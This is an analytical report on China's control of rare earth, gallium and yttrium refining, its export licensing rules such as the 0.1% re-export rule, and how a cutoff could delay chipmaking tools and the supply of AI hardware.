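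A general shortage of copper is a bigger concern than any disruption China could cause in the market. The IEA expects supply in 2035 to fall 25% short of demand. Data centres are not the main cause of the shortage, since their growth to 2030 would need 512,000 tonnes, under 2% of what the world refined in 2025. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables and some electrical equipment, although an aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current.

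Buying finished transformers or batteries from China creates a different kind of dependence, because the buyer relies on Chinese companies for every step of production. The IEA warns that transformers and power electronics for data centres depend on critical inputs from a few producers, "notably China", but doesn't give a figure. South Korea, Japan and European countries also make large transformers, but a developer who loses a Chinese order may have to wait four or five years for a replacement.

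A transformer made outside China may still contain Chinese materials. According to South Korean press accounts cited by Geopolitechs, the Chinese government wrote in 2025 to South Korean companies that used Chinese rare earths in transformers, batteries and other goods. The letters reportedly told them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors. The demand did not cover civilian data centres, but it shows that China can try to impose conditions on equipment made elsewhere.

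### How solvent extraction works

Most refineries separate rare earths by solvent extraction. The plant dissolves the concentrate in acid, then stirs the watery solution with an oily liquid, typically kerosene, containing a compound that binds to rare earth ions. When the stirring stops, the oil floats to the top and carries some of the rare earths with it.

Lanthanide ions get slightly smaller from the lightest element to the heaviest, and the usual compounds bind the smaller ones a little more strongly. After one stage, the oil therefore has slightly more of the heavier element and the water slightly more of the lighter one. Pumps send the oil and water to the next tanks in opposite directions, and the process repeats.

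Suppose a plant starts with equal amounts of two neighbouring elements, and each stage multiplies the ratio between them by 1.5. After n stages

ratio = 1.5ⁿ

Reaching 99.9% purity takes a ratio of about 1,000 to one, or 17 stages. Purifying the other element equally well takes another 17 in the opposite direction, so a single pair needs 34 stages under perfect conditions, and real plants need more. Ore contains over a dozen rare earths, so separating them all can take hundreds of stages, according to Sanderson. Finally, the plant washes each element out of the oil with acid, turns it into a solid and heats it to make the oxide.

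Refiners usually leave neodymium and praseodymium together. They are expensive to separate, and magnet makers can use either.

The equipment is simple but hard to run well. Acidity, flow rates and the mix of elements all affect how the rare earths divide between the oil and water, and a change in one tank spreads to the others. The IEA lists data on this division among the knowledge that companies outside China lack. Chinese refiners have built up this knowledge over decades of operation.

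### How China came to dominate refining

In the mid-1990s the United States was a close second to China in rare earth production, according to USGS. World output grew from 64,500 tonnes in 1994 to 390,000 in 2025. China still made only about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005. The Chinese government began treating rare earths as strategic minerals in the 1990s, restricting foreign companies' involvement, and has limited exports of processing technology since at least 2002.

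By-products helped the big Chinese producers. A refiner can't choose which rare earths its ore contains, and most of them are worth very little. The table shows the value of one tonne of rare earths in average bastnaesite at Johnston's 2025 prices.

| Element | Amount | Price per kilogram | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | 490 kg | $1.71 | $838 |
| Lanthanum | 330 kg | $1.00 | $330 |
| Neodymium | 120 kg | $73 | $8,760 |
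| Praseodymium | 43 kg | $74 | $3,182 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 0.46 kg | $239 and $1,010 | $233 |

Neodymium and praseodymium make up 16% of the weight and about 90% of the value. The refiner still has to process the other 84%, then sell, store or dispose of it. A country with large glass, catalyst and magnet industries can sell more of the output at home. Big magnet factories also give refiners steady orders, which let them run large plants at lower cost.

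China's taxes favour making magnets there. Domestic rare earth prices include 13% value-added tax, which a Chinese company can reclaim when it exports a magnet, but a foreign company that buys Chinese oxide or metal can't reclaim it. Sanderson reports that the Australian producer Lynas estimated foreign magnet makers pay 13–20% more for these materials as a result. Rare earths are about 40% of the cost of a magnet, so the magnet would cost 5–8% more to make. China also taxes imported oxides and metals, which encouraged foreign mines to sell China cheap concentrate and leave the processing to Chinese plants.

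China also kept costs down by tolerating pollution. Workers mine heavy rare earths from clay by pumping chemicals into the ground to wash the metals out, which can contaminate soil and water. Separation also leaves toxic sludge and radioactive waste. China eventually closed most of its clay mines because of severe environmental damage and illegal mining. Companies elsewhere usually face stricter rules from the start, which the IEA gives as one reason for their higher costs.

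The government gradually brought the industry under state control. It began managing production in 2006 and cracked down on what it called excessive mining from 2010. Since 2024, only two state-backed groups have received quotas for mining and separation. These quotas limit production and so influence world prices.

High Chinese rare earth quotas can make foreign projects unprofitable. China raised its quota substantially in 2023 and by a further 6% in 2024, to 270,000 tonnes. The price of mixed neodymium and praseodymium oxide fell from $124 a kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024. That reduced the value of the two metals in a tonne of bastnaesite rare earths from about $20,200 to $9,000. Sanderson argues that the extra supply helped to lower prices and put pressure on projects outside China. Weaker demand may also have contributed, so the fall doesn't prove that Beijing set out to ruin competitors.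 Investors still have to allow for another increase in the quota.

Production of gallium, germanium and indium became concentrated for a different reason: they are by-products of other metals. China can produce 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year but produced only 900 in 2025, so a new foreign producer would face a rival that could quickly increase supply.

Zinc and copper smelters elsewhere are also under pressure. China has accounted for over 90% of the growth in copper smelting since 2005, raising its share of capacity from 15% to 50%. Smelters now compete so hard for concentrate that the standard fee for processing it fell to zero in 2026, according to the IEA. If a zinc smelter closes, its country also loses any germanium or indium that the plant recovered.

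### China's reliance on Myanmar

China imported more rare earths in 2025 than it exported. It has largely used up its own clay deposits, so its refineries need foreign ore, especially for heavy rare earths. In the first ten months of 2025, Myanmar supplied 52% of China's imported rare earth raw materials, and the United States and Laos supplied about 24% each. The American share had already fallen sharply because the owner of the Mountain Pass mine stopped sending ore to China that year and began processing it in the United States.

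The supply from Myanmar depends on the course of a civil war. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force, seized important mines near the Chinese border, and it later imposed a 20% levy on exports. Shipments in March 2025 fell to just over 300 tonnes, 89% less than a year earlier. China closed border gates in retaliation, but trade recovered within weeks as the two sides negotiated. China also lost its supply of American ore, and its total rare earth imports fell by 24% in 2025, to about 101,000 tonnes.

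The rebels have limited leverage, since few refineries outside China can process their ore. Sanderson still considers China's reliance on Myanmar a fundamental weakness. Another possible reason for the April 2025 export controls, which came a month after shipments collapsed, is that China wanted to keep scarce heavy rare earths for its own factories. Beijing has since extended its production quotas to imported ore. Chinese magnet makers are also trying to use less dysprosium and terbium, but Sanderson expects this to take time and thinks there may be physical limits to how much some uses can be reduced.

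## Reading China's export controls

China's dominance in refining limits other countries only when its government delays or stops a shipment, which it does mainly through export licences issued by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Most of the rules are narrower than the "rare earth ban" that news reports often describe. Some concern only certain buyers, and two important sets are on hold. A reader judging a rule needs to know which item it lists, who will receive the item and what for, whether the rule covers goods made outside China, and whether it is in force.

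The Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations and a single list of "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses) followed in December 2024, according to the law firm guide *中国出口管制新规要点解析* by 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025). To get a licence, an exporter of a listed item sends MOFCOM the contract, a technical description and a certificate naming the end user and end use. An exporter with a good compliance record and steady customers can apply for a general licence instead of a new one for each deal.

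The ministry can approve shipments that require a licence, so a licence requirement is not a ban. When a notice states that applications will "in principle" not be permitted, the ministry will probably refuse them, but it can make exceptions.

### Gallium and germanium

Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to send gallium, germanium and several of their compounds, including gallium nitride and germanium dioxide, to any country.

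On 3 December 2024 the ministry added rules for exports to the United States in Notice No. 46 (MOFCOM, *商务部公告2024年第46号*, 2024). Clause 1 bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military use. Under clause 2, the ministry in principle refuses licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to any American buyer. It also checks the users and uses of graphite more strictly.

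The notice also makes traders in other countries liable. If a German company buys Chinese gallium and resells it to a chip maker in Texas in breach of clause 2, it breaks Chinese law. This applies to the Chinese material itself, and the notice has no rule for German products that contain a little of it.

### Seven rare earths

The most important rule today is Notice No. 18 of 4 April 2025, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第18号* (2025). It requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium to any country, and it has no end date. It covers the metals, their oxides and other compounds, many alloys, and sputtering targets, which chip factories use as the source material for thin films.

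The only magnets on the list are samarium-cobalt magnets and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. Neodymium itself is not listed, so the plain neodymium magnets that suit a cool-running hard drive need no licence. Cerium oxide for polishing wafers does not need one either, but the yttrium oxide that protects etching chambers and turbine blades does. The notice lists magnets and magnet powder but not the motors or drives that contain them.

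Customs can delay even goods that are not on the control list. Exporters must declare whether a shipment contains controlled items, and if customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the goods until the exporter resolves the doubt. A company shipping plain neodymium magnets may have to prove that the magnets contain no dysprosium.

### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 the Chinese government issued six more notices, which Geopolitechs lists with their starting dates.

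| Notice | What needs a licence | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Certain superhard materials and equipment for making diamond | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 56 | Equipment, ores and chemicals for rare earth production | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 57 | Five more rare earths | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 58 | Certain lithium batteries, battery materials and graphite anodes | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 61 | Trade between foreign countries in listed rare earth goods | 9 October and 1 December 2025 |
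| No. 62 | Rare earth technology and expertise | 9 October 2025 |

The five additional elements are holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. Adding them to the April list would leave only lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium uncontrolled, as Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* notes. (The seventeenth element, promethium, is radioactive and hardly traded.) Erbium matters for AI because amplifiers on long fibre-optic links use fibre containing it. Notice No. 57, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (2025), lists erbium fibre materials by name.

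Two of the notices would make it harder to build refineries elsewhere. The equipment list in No. 56, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025), includes solvent-extraction mixing tanks with a mixing chamber of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres. No. 62 covers know-how, including help with assembling, maintaining or repairing a production line. Licensing a patent, doing joint research or hiring a Chinese engineer can count as an export. An exporter also needs a licence for unlisted goods or services if it knows the customer will use them to process rare earths abroad.

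### How the 0.1% rule works

No. 61 attracted the most attention because it applies to companies outside China. Part 1 of its annex lists raw materials: the seven April metals, four types of alloy, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 lists products: sputtering targets, samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, and "parts, components and assemblies" containing those magnets.

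A foreign company needs a Chinese licence to export a Part 2 product from one foreign country to another if

value of Chinese Part 1 materials ÷ value of the product ≥ 0.1%

Suppose a Dutch company wants to ship a $200 million lithography machine to Taiwan. If the ministry treats the whole machine as the product, the company needs a licence if the machine contains $200,000 or more of listed Chinese material. The company doesn't need a licence to ship the machine to China.

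At the 2025 prices given in the previous section, the $200,000 limit is equivalent to about 840 kg of dysprosium oxide. If the magnets were 3% dysprosium, a machine would need roughly 28 tonnes of them to reach the limit. A single motor can reach it with far less magnet material. Suppose a $5,000 motor has 1 kg of the same magnets. The 30 grams of dysprosium would be worth about $7, or 0.14% of the motor's price, so the motor would need a licence if shipped alone.

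The ministry has not made clear which calculation applies to a motor inside a machine. The notice includes a template for a declaration that sellers must give the next buyer, and the template applies the test to "each independently usable item". If a replaceable motor counts as such an item, far more machines would need licences. The template also sets the limit at "more than" 0.1%, while the notice sets it at "0.1% or more", so a machine at exactly 0.1% meets the notice's threshold but not the template's. JETRO's *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, says it is unclear how companies should calculate the percentage.

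The 0.1% rule would not cover an accelerator chip, because the chip is neither a magnet nor a sputtering target. It could cover cooling fans and drives shipped for the same data centre if their magnets contain Chinese dysprosium or terbium. A chamber coating made from yttrium oxide wouldn't count towards the 0.1%, because the oxide isn't in Part 1, but a Chinese company still needs a licence under the April controls to export the oxide.

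### Goods made with Chinese technology

The second mechanism in No. 61 applies to anything in either part of the annex that a company makes abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separation, metal making, magnet making or recycling. It has no minimum percentage. A plant in Vietnam that uses Chinese separation technology on Australian ore would need a Chinese licence to export dysprosium oxide to Japan, even if none of the dysprosium had been in China.

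The English text most readers will find is a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In that version, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), this rule applies only to goods that also "use rare earths originally produced in China". The Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), has no such condition. *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, also treats Chinese technology as enough for the rule to apply. The difference matters to new refineries because many of them plan to avoid Chinese ore but may not be able to avoid Chinese methods.

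A third mechanism covers listed goods that come from China itself. A South Korean trader holding Chinese dysprosium magnets would need the ministry's permission to sell them to an American customer.

### Chips, memory and AI

Under No. 61, the ministry refuses an application in principle if the buyer is a foreign military, is on one of two lists of restricted companies, or is at least half owned by a listed company. It also refuses in principle if the goods could be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Exports for emergency medicine and disaster relief need no licence, only a report within ten working days.

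The ministry decides case by case when the goods are for

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for those chips
- developing AI with potential military uses.

"14 nanometres" is the name of a manufacturing generation introduced about a decade ago. All the leading accelerators are made with newer processes, so magnets for the machines in those factories would fall under this rule. The 256-layer memory limit seems aimed at flash storage, whose cells are stacked in hundreds of layers. High-bandwidth memory stacks only a dozen or so chips, so it would fall below the limit if each chip counts as one layer. The AI category has no technical limit, and officials could apply it to almost any general-purpose model.

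Under case-by-case review, the ministry can approve or refuse an application. JETRO notes that the ministry hasn't explained how this differs from ordinary review. The law firm Freshfields expects officials to take international politics into account (*China Intensifies Export Controls over Rare Earths and Related Technologies*, 2025). If they do, the same application could succeed during a truce but wait for months during a dispute, even if the rules stayed the same.

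### The American models

Geopolitechs matches each mechanism to an American one. The 0.1% rule is a version of the US "de minimis" rule, under which a foreign product needs an American licence if enough of its value comes from controlled American parts. The rule on Chinese technology copies the US "foreign direct product rule", which the United States has used to keep foreign-made chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's 50% ownership rule came ten days after the United States adopted its own.

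China's rules differ in some details from the American ones they copy. The usual American de minimis limit is 25%, which for the $200 million machine would mean $50 million of controlled American content, 250 times the Chinese figure. China's 14-nanometre limit closely follows the one in the 2022 US chip controls, but its limit for flash memory is 256 layers rather than 128.

China's commerce ministry defends controls on dual-use rare earths as a common international practice, in a statement carried by SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*. That is accurate as to the legal method. Mayer Brown objects to the scope, saying China's rules cover a wide range of ordinary commercial goods without reference to their security applications. For example, the $5,000 motor would need a licence even if it were going into a packaging machine.

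### Controls on Japan

In 2026, China has mostly targeted buyers rather than restricting more materials. On 6 January it banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, and for anything else that would add to Japan's military capabilities. MOFCOM cited remarks by Japan's leader that hinted at armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait.

*China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026), an article by the law firm GvW, compares this with clause 1 of the American notice. Both apply to traders anywhere in the world who pass on Chinese goods. The Japanese version is broader because its last category could include a civilian company whose products also help the armed forces. Many Japanese suppliers of chip materials and machine parts belong to large groups with defence businesses.

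The ministry then began naming companies. In February it placed 40 Japanese entities on two lists, according to Jiang and Xiong's *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (2026). On 29 June it added 20 more to each list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026).

Nobody may supply Chinese dual-use items to an entity on the Export Control List. Companies on the Watch List can still buy them, but CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* explains that the exporter needs an individual licence, a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods won't strengthen Japan's military. The normal time limit for a decision does not apply, so a long review could hurt a factory with two months of stock as much as a refusal would.

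### Ten American companies

On 22 June 2026 the ministry put ten American companies on the Export Control List. They include MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and the magnet maker USA Rare Earth, both central to US plans for replacing Chinese supply. Most of the others are in defence, aerospace or drones. Sadden (2026), writing for S&P Global, describes the measure as a full ban on dual-use exports to companies that previously needed only licences.

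The listing applies worldwide, so a Japanese trader is also barred from passing Chinese terbium to MP Materials. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), exporters can still ask for approval in exceptional circumstances. The ban covers only what the listed companies buy, so it does not stop MP Materials from mining ore or selling magnets. It also does not affect chip makers or cloud companies that are not on the list.

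MOFCOM (2026) linked the decision to the US government adding Chinese companies to its list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent two weeks earlier. Arnold & Porter points out that China chose mostly defence companies, which already traded little with China, and sees this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted to avoid a bigger conflict. The two rare earth companies fit that reading less well, because they are trying to end US dependence on Chinese refineries.

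In July the ministry also listed 14 European entities, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

### What is on hold, and until when

China suspended the whole October package on 7 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The order, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), came one day before Nos. 55 to 58 were due to take effect. The 0.1% rule and the rule on Chinese technology had not taken effect either, so companies have no experience of how the ministry would apply them. Only No. 62 and the part of No. 61 on goods from China had taken effect, and they were in force for about four weeks.

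The first suspension ran until 10 November 2026. The day before it expired, China extended it by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It now ends on 10 January 2027, and Global Trade Alert's database page *China* lists 11 January as the date No. 61 takes effect. The package would return that day unless the ministry acted again.

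A separate order, Notice No. 46, covers gallium, germanium and antimony. Clause 1 bans exports to military users, and clause 2 sets a presumption that the ministry will refuse licences for exports to American buyers. On 9 November 2025, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended clause 2 for a year, and on 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Clause 1 remains in force. American buyers also still need a licence under the 2023 licensing rule, although Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) could suggest otherwise, because it opens by reporting that China will suspend "dual-use export controls" on these metals.

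The change from a one-year suspension to a two-month extension makes planning harder. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the latest extension a sign of goodwill. The extension also gives Beijing an early chance to bring the rules back while it negotiates a broader trade deal with Washington. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that those negotiations are under way.

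Neither suspension covered the April 2025 licences. In October 2026 the ministry was still discussing how quickly it would approve rare earth licences for Europe, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Freshfields had predicted a year earlier that trade talks would ease licensing rather than end the controls, and so far the prediction has been right.

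China also still bans exports of its methods for separating rare earths and making metals, alloys and magnets. The ban dates from December 2023 and falls under an older system based on the Foreign Trade Law, so the suspension of No. 62 doesn't lift it. A foreign refinery may be able to buy Chinese mixing tanks until January, but it still can't buy the Chinese process for running them.

The table applies these rules to seven shipments. The last column assumes that both suspensions end and nothing else changes.

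| Shipment | Early December 2026 | If the suspensions end |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide, China to a toolmaker in California | Licence | Licence |
| Plain neodymium magnets, China to a drive maker | No licence | No licence |
| Gallium, China to a civilian US chip maker | Licence | Refused in principle |
| Gallium, China to the US military | Banned | Banned |
| Erbium fibre, China to a US network company | No licence | Licence |
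| The $5,000 motor, Japan to Taiwan, for a machine that makes 3-nanometre chips | No Chinese licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Terbium oxide, China to MP Materials | Banned, with rare exceptions | Banned, with rare exceptions |

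## Estimating what a mineral cutoff would do

A Chinese export ban stops a factory only if the factory runs out of something it can't replace. An analyst can estimate when that would happen from the months of stock a company holds, the share of its use that it can replace or buy by another route, and the time until new supply arrives. If the company keeps producing at its normal rate,

months until the stock runs out = months of stock ÷ (1 − share of use replaced)

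Suppose a maker of chip tools has a six-month stock of yttrium oxide and can replace half of what it uses, for example by buying from a refinery outside China. If the replacement supply is available immediately, the company draws down its stock at half the usual rate, so the stock lasts a year (6 ÷ 0.5). If the replacement takes three months to arrange, the company uses half its stock in the meantime. The other half then lasts six months, for a total of nine.

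When the stock is gone, the replacement still covers half of production, so

months of output lost = (months until new supply × share not replaced) − months of stock

The company loses six months' worth of output (24 × 0.5 − 6) if new supply takes 24 months to arrive, and nothing if it arrives within 12 months.

The analyst has to repeat this for every part, because one missing part can hold up a finished machine. A toolmaker with a year's supply of magnets still has to stop production after two months if the company that coats its chambers has only two months of yttrium oxide. Several companies may also be counting on the same replacement supplier. If ten of them each plan to buy half of what they need from one small refinery, most will get less.

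When these minerals are scarce, who gets them depends partly on who will pay more. Makers of AI hardware spend so little on these minerals that they can usually outbid other users. Paying more helps less when China forbids resale to a particular buyer and traders obey.

### Japan in 2010 and the magnet shortage of 2025

China stopped shipping rare earths to Japan in September 2010, after a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters, though Beijing never acknowledged an embargo. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to Sanderson. The embargo can't account for all of this 26-fold rise, because the period starts 20 months before the embargo and China was also restricting exports to other countries with quotas and duties. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged those limits at the World Trade Organization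 in 2012 and won the final ruling in August 2014, but few companies hold enough stock to last through a dispute of that length.

The magnet shortage of spring 2025 reached factories much faster. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on 4 April, and its magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Some car and industrial manufacturers reduced output, and several temporarily stopped production lines. By 4 June, the European car suppliers' association was reporting "significant disruption". A rare earth executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to General Motors had turned around mid-journey. The carmaker had signed a long-term contract with an American magnet company in 2023, but it was for future production, which does little to help in a sudden shortage.

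By July, magnet shipments to the United States were back at their 2024 average, and China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024. A company with three months of the right magnets in stock could have avoided the shortage. The companies that stopped production either had less than three months' stock or lacked one particular type.

Foreign magnet makers did worse than magnet buyers. China's exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025, and its exports of the seven controlled elements declined over the year. The annual magnet figures therefore do not show the shortage of materials that a competing magnet factory would need.

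### Gallium, germanium and trade through third countries

The US Geological Survey modelled a gallium and germanium cutoff shortly before China banned sales of both to American buyers in December 2024. *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a complete halt to China's net exports would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). Gallium alone would account for $3.1 billion and germanium alone for $0.4 billion.

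Semiconductor manufacturers would bear over 40% of the loss, or about $1.4 billion. Gallium prices could rise by more than 150% and germanium prices by 26%, but USGS expected shortages to cause more of the loss than higher prices. The total loss would be about 0.01% of US GDP. A cutoff could still be serious for particular factories, and the estimate does not show whether AI chips would be among the lost output.

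Trade figures for the first weeks of the ban are hard to interpret. US imports of gallium and germanium materials fell 36% between December 2024 and February 2025, according to S&P Global. Imports from China fell 33%, slightly less than imports from everywhere else, so the ban can't be the only explanation. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that by July, imports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the ban also covered, were on track to equal or exceed their earlier levels, though at higher prices.

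Antimony shows the clearest signs of rerouting. Thailand and Mexico were two of the top three markets for Chinese antimony in 2025, although neither was in the top ten in 2023. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter, one of which reopened only in April. Ram Ben Tzion, whose company checks shipping records, saw clear evidence that traders were passing Chinese goods through third countries, but the data did not identify the companies.

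Rerouting explains less of the gallium trade. China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered in 2026, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, so traders had little newly exported gallium to reroute. Yet total US imports rose strongly in 2025, with less than 5% coming directly from China. Since China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, much of the increase probably came from recycled metal or from stocks in other countries. Stocks eventually run out, so the full effect of the cutoff may not appear in the 2025 figures.

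The USGS model underestimated germanium prices, which roughly doubled in 2025. It also assumed a loss of gallium supplies that US importers avoided that year. Lifting a ban doesn't guarantee that trade will resume, since China's gallium exports stayed low after it suspended the ban in November 2025.

### The 2026 controls on Japan

Japan has faced the longest cutoff of recent years. China effectively blocked yttrium shipments to Japan in November 2025 and officially banned dual-use exports for Japanese military purposes in January 2026, according to Naumova's *FT* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant of *Financial Times* reporting. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the stalled goods as mainly related to the defence industry. Yttrium and dysprosium also have many civilian uses, and civilian companies have faced shortages.

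Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, 74% less. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported these Japanese government figures in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). The article opens by applying the fall of more than 80% to all of Japan's rare earth imports, but that figure is for dysprosium alone.

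By July, company filings showed the shortage of critical minerals spreading to the wider Japanese economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*). In October, Japan asked the United States to help persuade Beijing to ease the controls. Japan's yttrium stocks would last only a few more months. *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that the shortage could become acute before the end of the year.

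The formula gives a rough estimate of Japan's initial stock. If stocks last until January 2027, they will have lasted 14 months, with imports covering about 26% of normal use. That implies an initial stock of about ten months of normal use (14 × 0.74). The real figure is lower if Japanese companies were already buying extra yttrium in early 2025, or if they have since cut their use.

Yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China in October and $1,150–1,175 elsewhere, about 130 times as much. At the higher price, the 300 tonnes the United States uses in a year would cost about $345 million instead of $2.7 million. Turbine and chip companies could afford the higher price, so their main risk is that no supplier has enough to sell.

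Japan's experience also shows that diversifying supply can be slow. Its government began financing the Australian producer Lynas in 2011, and Sanderson considers Japan the most successful country at reducing its dependence on China. But China still supplied about 76% of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026, and Japan continued to rely on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium.

### What chipmakers have in stock

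ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. *The world's chip supply chain is bracing for fallout* (Afanasieva, Wu and Eastland, 2025) reports that, after China announced its October 2025 rules, a person familiar with the company expected its shipments to be delayed by weeks because re-exports would need Chinese approval. China suspended that requirement before it took effect, so the estimate was never tested.

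ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company and its suppliers had materials for "the next couple of months" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*). Dassen also told reporters that ASML had alternatives, but was more concerned about limits on trade over the next three years (Reuters, 2025). If the stock would last three months on its own and the alternatives cover half of ASML's needs, it would last six months.

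TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators, has far larger rare earth stocks. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, estimated that its supplies would last one to two years, according to 3DTested's *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*. Hou added that switching to suppliers in Australia and elsewhere would take time. His estimate covers TSMC's own materials, and its toolmakers and parts suppliers may have much smaller stocks.

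Taiwan's economic ministry was also fairly calm in October 2025. It said the island gets its rare earths mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan, but that the ministry would watch for indirect effects through prices and supply chains. These effects are a bigger concern now that Japan is short of rare earths. European and American suppliers may also depend on Chinese refineries, as German yttrium exporters do.

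American chip companies were less sure of their exposure. An official at one told Afanasieva and colleagues that the company was still trying to find out which of its products contained Chinese rare earths and feared that licensing would halt its supply chain. A manager at another thought the clearest risk was a rise in magnet prices.

A delay in shipping machines affects chip output less at first, because existing machines keep working. Suppose chip factories plan to expand their advanced capacity by 30%, spread evenly over a year. A six-week halt in deliveries would leave them about 3.5 percentage points behind until the machines arrived. With no new machines all year, capacity would end the year 23% below plan (100 instead of 130). Losing a material that factories use up, such as yttrium oxide, could eventually also reduce the output of existing machines.

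### Does China have a veto over AI hardware?

Donald Trump reacted to the October 2025 rules by accusing China of trying to hold the world "captive". Gracelin Baskaran, a minerals specialist at CSIS, thought China had enough leverage to make companies worldwide comply. China would have a real veto over AI hardware only if it controlled the supply of an essential material, users had no quick substitute, their stocks ran out before new supply arrived, and China could withstand the consequences of a cutoff.

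China controls most of the refining of gallium, yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, but this doesn't let Beijing decide where every kilogram goes after export. Afanasieva and colleagues note that it is unclear how China would track rare earths in the trace amounts covered by its October rules.

Gallium in power converters and magnets in data storage have substitutes, but yttrium in chamber coatings is much harder to replace. A country could block the supply of AI hardware by cutting off just one such material, if the machines can't run without it and no other country supplies enough.

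Stockpiles offer more protection than is sometimes assumed, but their size varies between companies and countries. Japan's yttrium stocks have lasted about a year, and TSMC reported having one to two years' supply of rare earths, but some carmakers stopped production within two months in 2025. If a small supplier of chip-tool parts holds as little as those carmakers did, TSMC's own stockpile will not prevent delays in getting machines or repairs.

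China loses very little revenue when it stops selling a cheap material. Japan imported about 580 tonnes less yttrium in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop worth about $5 million at $9 a kilogram. A ban on all magnet exports would cost China much more, because Beijing wants to sell finished magnets and the products that contain them. China also buys a large share of the world's rare earth products, which limits the damage from losing foreign customers.

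The larger harms to China are retaliation and lost influence. A cutoff raises prices outside China and makes foreign refineries more profitable. Governments that have experienced one are also more willing to pay for alternatives. China can therefore expect less leverage from the same material in a later dispute, although Japan's experience suggests that the decline can take more than a decade.

On this evidence, China can delay chipmaking tools and make parts more expensive, and a long cutoff of yttrium could reduce chip production. The evidence is weaker that China could block AI hardware production as a whole. No past cutoff has stopped production of advanced chips, though none has combined a worldwide ban on yttrium with effective policing of resale.

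### Leverage on both sides

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks, such as those for bank payments and internet traffic, tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off its rivals, which they called the chokepoint effect. It can also use the hub to learn what others are doing, which they called the panopticon effect. A government that owns a hub also needs laws and officials capable of using it.

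China's rare earth industry fits the theory well. It had dominated refining for years before the Export Control Law of 2020 gave the government a system for using that position. Licence applications also give the government information about users. German carmakers, for example, had to promise with each batch of magnets not to use them for military purposes. Sanderson notes that Beijing can learn things from these applications that Western companies don't know about their own supply chains. It can then choose the targets that a delay would hurt most.

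The United States controls other hubs. American companies sell advanced chips, much of the software used to design them, and some of the machines that make them. In May 2025 Washington began requiring licences to sell chip-design software to China, partly in response to China's rare earth controls. It also suspended some sales of jet-engine components and semiconductor technology, according to Fortune (2025). When China expanded its controls that October, Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software".

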